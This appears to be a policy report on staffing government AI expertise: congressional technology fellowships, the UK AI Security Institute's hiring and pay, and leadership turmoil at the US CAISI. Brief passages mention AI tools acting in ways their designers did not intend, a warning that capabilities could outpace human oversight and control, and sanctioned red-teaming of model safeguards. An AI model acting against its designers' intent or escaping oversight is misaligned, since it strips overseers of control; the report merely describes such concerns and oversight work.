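Fellows must be US citizens. Senior fellows need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study and serve from January to December, while early-career fellows need two to six years' experience and finish in October. In 2026 the stipend was $96,720 for the year for senior fellows and $6,125 a month for early-career fellows, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. In 2027 these rise to $100,600 for the year and $6,500 a month, or $65,000 in total for an early-career fellow. Both rates are well below Horizon's standard salary.

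According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of the 130 fellows placed by December 2025, or about 27 per cent, had moved into permanent congressional jobs. Five of the 35 came from that year's cohort of 14. TechCongress describes all 35 as serving in Congress, but the number still there is probably lower, because it added the five to an earlier total of 30 without subtracting anyone who had since left.

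### Fellows from AAAS and Horizon

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Capitol Hill since 1973, starting with seven fellows. It now places more than 250 fellows a year across all branches of the federal government, according to *Who We Are*, a page by the fellowship programme's alumni group, the STPF network. Most of these fellowships are unrelated to AI.

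In 2023 AAAS added a cohort of six AI fellows, funded partly by technology companies. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) that the fellows went for a year each to the offices of Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, and to the Senate Banking Committee. They came from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. AAAS continued the program the following year, with fellows including Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist at UC Santa Cruz.

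Professional societies also sponsor temporary advisers in congressional offices. One of them, Joel Berry, managed Senator Kelly's portfolio on AI, quantum technology and space, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which sponsored him as a fellow.

Horizon made nine Republican and six Democratic placements, while TechCongress's 2026 cohort leaned Democratic. The numbers are small, so Horizon's split may reflect which offices asked for help more than any plan.

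### What fellows have worked on

Bills carry members' names but not those of their staff, so outsiders rely on the fellow, the host office or the fellowship sponsor to learn what a fellow did. Sponsors have an incentive to overstate a fellow's contribution.

According to TechCongress' *Our Impact*, its fellows helped to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and supported Senator John Thune's AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023. That bill, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have made companies assess the effects of their AI systems. But "helped" and "supported" could mean anything from drafting the main provisions to handling logistics. The clearest example of a fellow's work becoming law is the National Secure Data Service Act, which is about sharing data between agencies. TechCongress says its fellows contributed to that act. A 2018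 evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, looked at what technologists can add to an office but did not set out to judge how well they had performed.

The Senate's 2023 AI forums show how easily people can assume that a placement led to influence. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran these private meetings between senators and outside experts with Heinrich, Rounds and a third colleague. Heinrich and Rounds each had a new AAAS fellow when the forums began that September. The fellows probably helped their senators prepare, since that is their job. But because the meetings were closed, outsiders can't trace a particular question or proposal to either fellow. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the decision to close the meetings a consequential mistake.

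Fellows' work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee is better documented. Horizon's profile of one fellow there lists "supporting export controls" as part of her work, according to the Washington Examiner. Rahul Hebbar, a TechCongress fellow with the committee's majority staff in 2025, then took a permanent job there covering export controls on emerging technology. The next TechCongress fellow, Alexander Koch, arrived in 2026 to work on export controls and semiconductors. The committee's repeated use of fellows on this subject and its decision to hire one are decent evidence that they were useful, but don't show which provisions, if any, the fellows wrote or whether the committee would have acted differently without them.

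The most disputed case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellowship his office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

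The remaining coincidence of timing and subject is suggestive, because a Senate office would naturally consult a technically trained adviser on a chip bill. But many national security conservatives favour strict controls for their own reasons, and Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow. Horizon says that hosts direct all of its fellows' work, which would make Banks responsible for the bill even if the fellow had drafted all of it.

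More powerful people decided the bill's fate. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the text in his package of amendments to the defence bill, and the White House adviser David Sacks urged Republican senators to take it out, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed the text anyway. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) noted that the House version of the defence bill did not contain it. In December negotiators left the text, which Nvidia had lobbied against, out of the final bill. Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he got into the Senate's next defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act, one of the three bills that Scott approved in December, would block sales of Nvidia's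 Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Short terms, wide portfolios and low pay

Bills die if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and a fellow who helps draft one will often leave before its outcome is known. Fellows also work in a congressional office for less than the advertised term. TechCongress fellows spend three weeks of January in orientation and look for a host office in February and March, so an early-career fellow who starts in mid-March gets about seven and a half months in the office.

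Many fellows can't spend all of their time on AI. Van Epps's fellow covers issues ranging from the Space Force to education. An office of eight people needs someone to cover those issues, and a fellow who refuses to help with other work is unlikely to be popular. As a result, the office's technology expert may have only a day or two a week for technology.

Moore wanted expertise to "live in-house", which requires fellows to stay. But congressional salaries are low by technology industry standards, and an engineer who accepts a pay cut for a year may not accept it for ten. A House member also pays all staff out of a fixed allowance, so hiring the fellow can mean not hiring someone else. Aides often leave for better-paid work or because their member has lost an election. Lin found that little of what they know is written down, so the next fellow may have to start again with a supervisor who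 is also new.

### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 and take over in January. Committee staff will change much more than members' offices, because the majority party gets most committee posts. House rules guarantee the minority a third of the first 30 staff positions on a committee, and by 2002 it had a third of all staff positions on nearly every committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). If the new House follows that division, Republicans will lose half their committee staff and Democrats will double theirs. Senate rules also let the minority claim at least a third of the money for committee staff, and in 2011 the party leaders agreed on a standard formula for dividing it, according to another Congressional Research Service report.

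Many aides have lost their jobs when control of Congress changed. After Republicans won the House in 2010, Politico estimated that up to 1,800 Democratic aides would be laid off, a figure repeated in Federal News Network's *Post-election exodus* (2010). Even a new chair from the same party may want different people. When Jason Chaffetz took over the House Oversight Committee from a fellow Republican, he began by reviewing all 65 staff he inherited, according to Quinn's *Change Up* (2015).

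The upheaval has mostly not affected the fellowships of TechCongress's 2026 fellows, but it does affect their search for jobs. The early-career fellows finished in October and the senior ones finish in December, with an optional extra month for writing and job-hunting. Fellows who worked for the Democratic staff of the Oversight and Judiciary committees are looking for work as those staffs expand. Those on the Republican side of Foreign Affairs and the China committee will be competing with experienced aides who have lost their posts, and former fellows with permanent jobs on Republican committee staffs could be laid off. The China committee also needs a House vote to continue, because select committees must be re-created in each new Congress.

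The 12-month placements that Horizon fellows started in the summer of 2026 run through the handover. Horizon will keep paying the fellows, but a committee that has lost half its posts may have nobody to supervise them, and the minority has much less legislation to work on. Fellows in members' offices should be less affected, unless the member is leaving.

The biggest change for specialists on Democratic committee staffs will be their members' new power to demand answers from AI companies. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend, Claims Journal reports. As chairs, they will be able to compel testimony, which they could not do in the minority, and they will need staff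 who can tell whether the answers are complete. New laws will be harder to pass, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The advisers will therefore probably spend much of 2027 on investigations and on drafting bills for a time when they might pass.

Some senators also want a new committee. In a letter published on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee on AI with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the party leadership, prefers a joint committee of both houses, according to Giella (2026). Either committee would need an entirely new staff able to handle demanding subjects. For example, Hickenlooper suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which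 AI systems develop their own successors. AI already writes much of the code at the companies that build it, so anyone drafting such a ban would have to distinguish prohibited uses of AI from ordinary ones. TechCongress's next fellows will choose their hosts in February and March, and they will go elsewhere unless the Senate has set up a committee by then.

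## How the UK institute recruits and keeps technical staff

Congress relies heavily on fellows paid by outside bodies, but the British government employs its own AI specialists at the UK institute. They test frontier models, often before release, study ways to make AI systems safer, and brief ministers and officials. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, explained that this work belonged inside government because developers had no common standard for testing their own models, and because some national security tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can use. The institute therefore needed people who could do much the same work as researchers at AI companies, and it had to hire them as civil servants.

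### From a taskforce to more than 100 technical staff

The institute grew out of a small team set up earlier in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. By early 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers since the previous October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. In its annual report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), then the institute's parent department, put the technical staff at more than 100. The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first counts only new arrivals and the second is a minimum. Neither includes staff in policy, operations or strategy.

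As of June 2026, the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year, more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page. It had almost six times the funding of the US institute and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The hiring pilot of 2024

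British departments can usually make temporary appointments without open competition, and the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, audits them later. But under the Commission's *Exceptions*, departments need prior approval for such appointments at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (director grade), or on a salary that reaches the bottom of that band. An experienced AI engineer can earn that much without managing anyone, so the institute would have had to seek approval for each such recruit individually.

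In 2024 the institute raised the problem with the regulator, the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the people the institute wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. DSIT argued that the team had to start quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked the skills. The Commission agreed to pilot an arrangement called class approvals, which lets a department make several exceptional appointments before it knows whom it will choose, as long as it follows conditions set in advance.

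The conditions covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. At first the institute could hire only a few people this way. It reported regularly on whom it had hired, and the Commission checked that it was keeping to the conditions, then raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make.

These safeguards protect merit better than they protect openness. The interviews test whether a candidate can do the job, but an exception allows the institute to appoint someone without considering anyone else. It still advertises many technical jobs publicly, with closing dates, so there is often a competition. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, lists six possible stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview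 and a final interview with senior leaders. Completing all six within a week would be hard. In its account, the Commission does not say how long the institute now takes.

The Civil Service Commission, the regulator, publishes the names, job titles and terms of most people whom departments appoint by exception at or above Pay Band 2. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (Civil Service Commission, 2025) lists 15 recruits to the institute between April and October 2025. They include the head of testing, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) and the chief information security officer, as well as several software and research engineers, who are probably listed because of their pay. The institute may have hired others this way on lower salaries. Across the whole civil service, the Commission considered 176 exceptions at this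 level between January and November 2025 (Owen, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, 2025).

The pilot started in a year when exceptions were attracting attention. Citing interest in several recent appointments, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. DSIT had made 16 exceptions in those two months. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, DSIT called that number typical and said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute. The Commission was largely satisfied with what it found across government, but told departments to justify each exception more clearly and to have more than one person authorise it.

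The regulator has since extended class approvals to other organisations. Its 2025 list shows class or bulk approvals in use for school improvement advisers at the Department for Education, academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers at the Competition and Markets Authority. The list does not separate class approvals from bulk approvals, which cover people the department has already named. Only the institute used the approvals to hire people directly, as the other cases were all secondments.

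The jobs are temporary, which is a drawback for recruits. All 15 people on the list received 24-month appointments. The Commission recorded the heads of testing and alignment in April 2025, so their terms should end by about spring 2027. Extending an appointment at this level requires the Commission's approval again, and a permanent post normally requires an open competition. The institute could lose several important people at about the same time unless it starts those competitions early.

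### How the pay allowance works

Faster hiring does not fix low pay, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salary. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement, from July 2026, gives the rates, which the institute was still using in September.

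| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 | about £21,600 |
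| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

An engineer hired at the top of level 5 earns £115,000, made up of a £61,620 civil service salary and a £53,380 allowance. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, about £17,900, into a pension. The same percentage of the full £115,000 would be about £33,300. The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 per cent of pay, depending on the level, and accounts for the entire difference in pay between levels 6 and 7.

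Even £145,000 is well under half of the $500,000 median for software engineers that Salvador and colleagues quote, a figure that probably reflects pay at Anthropic. The institute's budget does not fully explain the gap. A hundred people at level 7 would cost about £16.7 million in pay and pension contributions, a quarter of the £66 million. The rest has to cover other staff and research costs, but the budget seems to leave room for higher salaries if civil service pay policy allowed them.

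The institute therefore has to attract people with things other than money. It offers access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, found that these were worth more than he had expected. When he left Google DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about had to happen inside AI companies, and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving in 2026, he calls that assumption "a bad take". He thinks companies' safety teams tend to try a fairly narrow set of approaches, which leaves a lot for independent researchers to do. He also describes the institute as his favourite job to date. Irving still advises the institute and encourages people to apply, so he is not a neutral source,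 but his change of mind about independent research is specific enough to be useful.

### Nationality and security vetting

The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas most US federal posts are open only to citizens. The institute's policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status in the UK.

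Security vetting limits whom the institute can hire. Every recruit must pass a criminal record check and a basic personnel check, and some jobs require further vetting. According to the careers page, applicants usually need to have lived in the UK for at least two years for a Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance, and at least ten for Developed Vetting, the highest of the three. However, the July advertisement lists a five-year requirement for a job that needs Security Clearance.

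An engineer who has just moved from San Francisco may therefore work at the institute without being able to see classified material. Peter Wallich, formerly the institute's senior AI risk manager, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long and restrictive vetting can stop experts who are new to the country from contributing to classified discussions. That weakens one of the original reasons for putting the testers inside government. Wallich also criticised name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels, which can make it harder to spot people with unusual specialisms, and rigid promotion structures, which frustrate existing staff.

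### Who has led the institute

| Post | Earlier holders | Latest known holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | | Ian Hogarth, as of June 2026 |
| Vice-chair | | Jade Leung, under an appointment of September 2026 |
| Director | Oliver Ilott; Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete, since August 2026 |
| Chief strategy officer | | Nate Burnikell, since August 2026 |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung, until the end of September 2026 | No successor announced with Leung's departure |
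| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving, until 2026 | No successor named in Irving's account |
| Research director | Geoffrey Irving; Yarin Gal | Chris Summerfield, as of June 2026 |

The early technical leaders came from universities and the companies whose models they would test. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving had led a team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. Summerfield came from Oxford. Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor and entrepreneur.

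Beaumont, by contrast, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. His appointment as interim director in autumn 2025 appeared to "cement" the institute's focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He returned to GCHQ less than a year later, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

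De Zoete, his successor, is a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI for years and helped to set up the institute. Burnikell is a career civil servant who led on safety at the 2023 taskforce and later ran the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* biography. Both know how government works, but with Irving gone and Leung no longer full-time, the institute has lost two of the people best able to argue with an AI company's chief scientist as equals.

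Leung was also the institute's most direct link to the prime minister. In August 2025 she succeeded Matt Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining chief technology officer. She reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser*. This let the institute get its findings to the top of government quickly, but it took much of her time away from the institute and depended on her alone.

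Jade Leung gave up both her full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay at the institute as vice-chair and become security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. It also said that the prime minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course".

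The new taskforce was part of a reorganisation that Andy Burnham carried out soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. He split up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The taskforce sits in the prime minister's office and sets AI strategy. Ilott, the institute's founding director, leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The institute is therefore now closer to the prime minister, and the taskforce will use much of its advice.

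The move also has drawbacks. The Institute for Government, a think tank, observed that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation when the government broke it up, and expected more uncertainty and a loss of focus. One problem for recruitment is that the Commission had agreed the hiring allowance with DSIT, so the Cabinet Office presumably has to take over that arrangement or negotiate another.

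### What the staff have produced

The institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by mid-2026, according to DSIT. The best public evidence that these tests matter is in system cards, where developers describe a new model and the checks they ran on it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute, Transformer reported. Companies have little reason to credit outsiders with finding flaws that did not exist. But the lists do not show how serious the flaws were or whether the companies would have found them on their own.

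The institute also publishes research, including its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which came out in the financial year that ended in March 2026. In a later study, the institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap suggests how long ministers have after a leading company develops a dangerous capability before anyone can download something similar. Other staff have published work on AI persuasion in *Science*.

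*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators run their tests on Inspect, the institute's free software. Wallich and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants.

Advice to ministers is mostly private, but Irving says that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He also says that many policy choices have drawn on the institute's research in ways the public can't see, so outsiders can't verify this.

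The institute's advice became much more visible in November 2026. On the 29th, its two leaders sent the prime minister a four-page letter warning, while stressing their uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day, his office published it as the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham read the passage to a committee of senior MPs. He also set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He credited Rishi Sunak, the prime minister in 2023, with creating the institute.

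Press reports made the institute's letter sound more certain than the passages Burnham read out. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reported that the institute told him AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment. In the passage he had just read, the institute called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

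The letter probably strengthened a decision Burnham was already moving towards. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He told the MPs that his statement also drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Byrne's committee had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier. Still, few prime ministers have quoted their technical staff at such length when announcing a change of policy, and the institute could write with authority because it had tested the models itself.

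### Departures and access by agreement

Several people who helped build the institute have left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and to start an alignment research nonprofit. Wallich joined the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit. None of them left for an AI company's salary, but a few prominent cases can't show how often more junior engineers do.

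The best-known move to a company is Clifford's. He preceded Leung as the prime minister's adviser, did much to shape Britain's AI strategy, and joined Anthropic in 2026. That September he resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). A similar conflict could arise at the institute, where engineers on two-year appointments test the models of companies that may later employ them. The engineers have a reason to do impressive work, since the companies will see it, but also a reason to avoid antagonising those companies.

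Better recruitment can't fix the institute's greatest weakness, which is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or act on its findings. Its most valuable work therefore depends on agreements that a company can end. Other governments can interfere too. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute got its access back after 17 days, a long delay given that its work often has to be done in the short period before a model's release.

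Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies meet a common standard and do more research on how to verify what AI developers and AI systems are doing. Both kinds of work would use the staff's skills even if an American company or president cut off access. But the pair also warn against overstretching the technical staff, who would have to take on this work while still testing each new model that companies agree to share. The institute would need an Act of Parliament to gain a right to see the models, and an Act could bind an American developer only as far as that developer does business in Britain.

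## How the US institute was staffed, cut and reorganised

The US institute has no more legal power over AI companies than the UK institute, and it has had much less money and far less stable leadership. Its first director left in February 2025. The government chose a new director in April 2026 but dropped him within days, and his replacement resigned in July. The technical staff kept testing frontier models throughout, but in June 2026 administration officials restricted what they could publish.

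### A small unit inside NIST

The Commerce Department put the institute in NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not license or punish companies. This probably made developers more willing to share their models for testing, but it also meant that neither companies nor other parts of the government had to act on the institute's findings.

Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's first director. NIST announced that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had named Paul Christiano head of AI safety, Adam Russell chief vision officer, and Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Christiano had led model alignment work at OpenAI. Like the UK institute, the US one gave a senior technical post to someone who had worked at a company whose models it would test.

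OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help the institute develop guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The institute and its UK counterpart jointly tested a model before its release. The Commerce and State Departments brought similar bodies from other countries to San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network.

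### The dismissals threatened in February 2025

The institute survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025. A bigger threat came a month later, when Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Across the government, the administration was dismissing staff on probation, who have little job protection. Probation usually lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were still on it because the institute was so new. Axios could not tell whether the administration objected to their work or just found them easiest to dismiss.

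Senior officials sent mixed signals. The institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. But at his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

The confirmed departures were at the top. Kelly had announced hers about two weeks before the reports of mass dismissals. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards body, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head when the threat of dismissals arose. Neither Meyer nor Axios gives a number for dismissals at the institute, and Axios noted that other agencies had dismissed people and then brought them back. The institute survived, although Meyer had thought the cuts might destroy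 it. Transformer reported that Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and the institute was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

The institute's newer staff could be exposed in the same way again, since its direct-hire posts may begin with a one-year trial period.

### The change to CAISI

The administration kept the institute but wanted a different name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 2025) described a draft press release under which the renamed body would keep largely the same responsibilities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had proposed calling it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lutnick instead chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

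The institute's work changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for capabilities that could threaten national security. Under the official duties listed by NIST, staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and give more attention than before to foreign competition. They are to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and argue abroad against regulation of American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute 17 tasks.

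According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), the staff's agreements gave them privileged access to models before and after release. Developers waived their terms of service so that the staff could try to get past a model's safeguards, and the staff shared their results with the developer in confidence. The institute also chaired a taskforce on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments responsible for energy, defence and homeland security.

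### Recruitment from December 2025

On 19 December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to register through a short online form. They could take a federal job, come as guest researchers or work with the institute through a nonprofit. The institute wanted software engineers, AI researchers, structural biologists, cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, and people who could check that a test measures what it is supposed to. It offered posts in Washington and in downtown San Francisco. The San Francisco office matters for recruitment because many AI engineers live nearby, and an engineer who would accept lower pay for a few years may still not want to move across the country.

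The institute could fill federal posts by direct hire, but attracting people was evidently still a concern. In the March presentation, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

By the end of September the drive had stopped. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Testing whether attackers can hijack or manipulate AI systems |
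| Applied Systems | Measuring how AI performs in real use, including its effect on productivity |
| Chem/Bio | Testing chemical and biological capabilities |
| Cyber | Testing hacking capabilities |
| Frontier Assessment | Comparing American and foreign models and briefing officials |
| Partnerships | Managing agreements with companies and developing guidelines |

None of the six teams was hiring. The Applied Systems team still took part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies, which takes applications in February and August. The institute can employ only US citizens, so it can't fill gaps with foreign researchers as the UK institute can.

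The halt may have begun before the end of September, because the page's latest update, made a day after Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", may have changed only the terminology. NIST gives no reason for the halt. It could be due to the lack of a permanent director, since a new director would want a say in hiring, or to the size of the budget.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, but he was out of the job within days. Anthropic, his most recent employer, was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk.

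Accounts differ on whether Burns had started and why he left. The Washington Post reported that the government asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Transformer also says the White House removed him, four days into his tenure, and that people attributed this partly to hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, gives the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

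The two versions conflict less than they seem to, since a new federal employee can spend the first week on paperwork and Burns could have been in his fourth day and still in onboarding. Both sides agree that Commerce chose him and then changed its mind very quickly. They disagree about who made the decision, and Commerce has not publicly explained it. The timing makes Anthropic the most likely reason, but the evidence for that comes from press reports of what officials said privately.

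His replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. On 20 July 2026, about three months after his appointment, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was leaving.

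Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and other outlets reported that Fall had resigned. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had announced him simply as "the next Director". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, gave two accounts in a letter of 13 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He wrote that Fall had resigned, but later, in a question to Lutnick, he wrote that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men.

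The sources in Khanna's letter do not support the claim that Fall was "ousted". Those cited for the question include a Wall Street Journal article from June, before Fall left, and the Transformer article, which describes him as still in charge. Khanna may have conflated the two departures. Fall could have resigned under pressure, but no published account describes any, so "resigned" is the safer word.

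Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting director of the institute. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It still had not done so more than three months later, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Raman therefore runs the institute alongside the rest of NIST.

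### What the institute stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order also directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. The institute was already doing similar tests. Some officials complained that the order gave the institute's work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

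The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, according to Gizmodo, that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The institute could keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

The institute has published some research since the June instruction, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's online list of publications includes three assessments of models from after the instruction, as well as guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

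All three assessments are of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the UK institute, followed six days later. The testers had Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, which the written findings do not name. The third assessment covers GLM-5.3, released in August.

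American models therefore still appear in public reports, but only for comparison. How much the institute had been publishing about them before June is less clear. The list includes a joint test with the UK institute from before the 2025 renaming, but the later assessments for which it names the model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, are also of Chinese systems. So the June instruction may mainly have blocked reports that the institute was preparing or would have written later, rather than ended a regular series.

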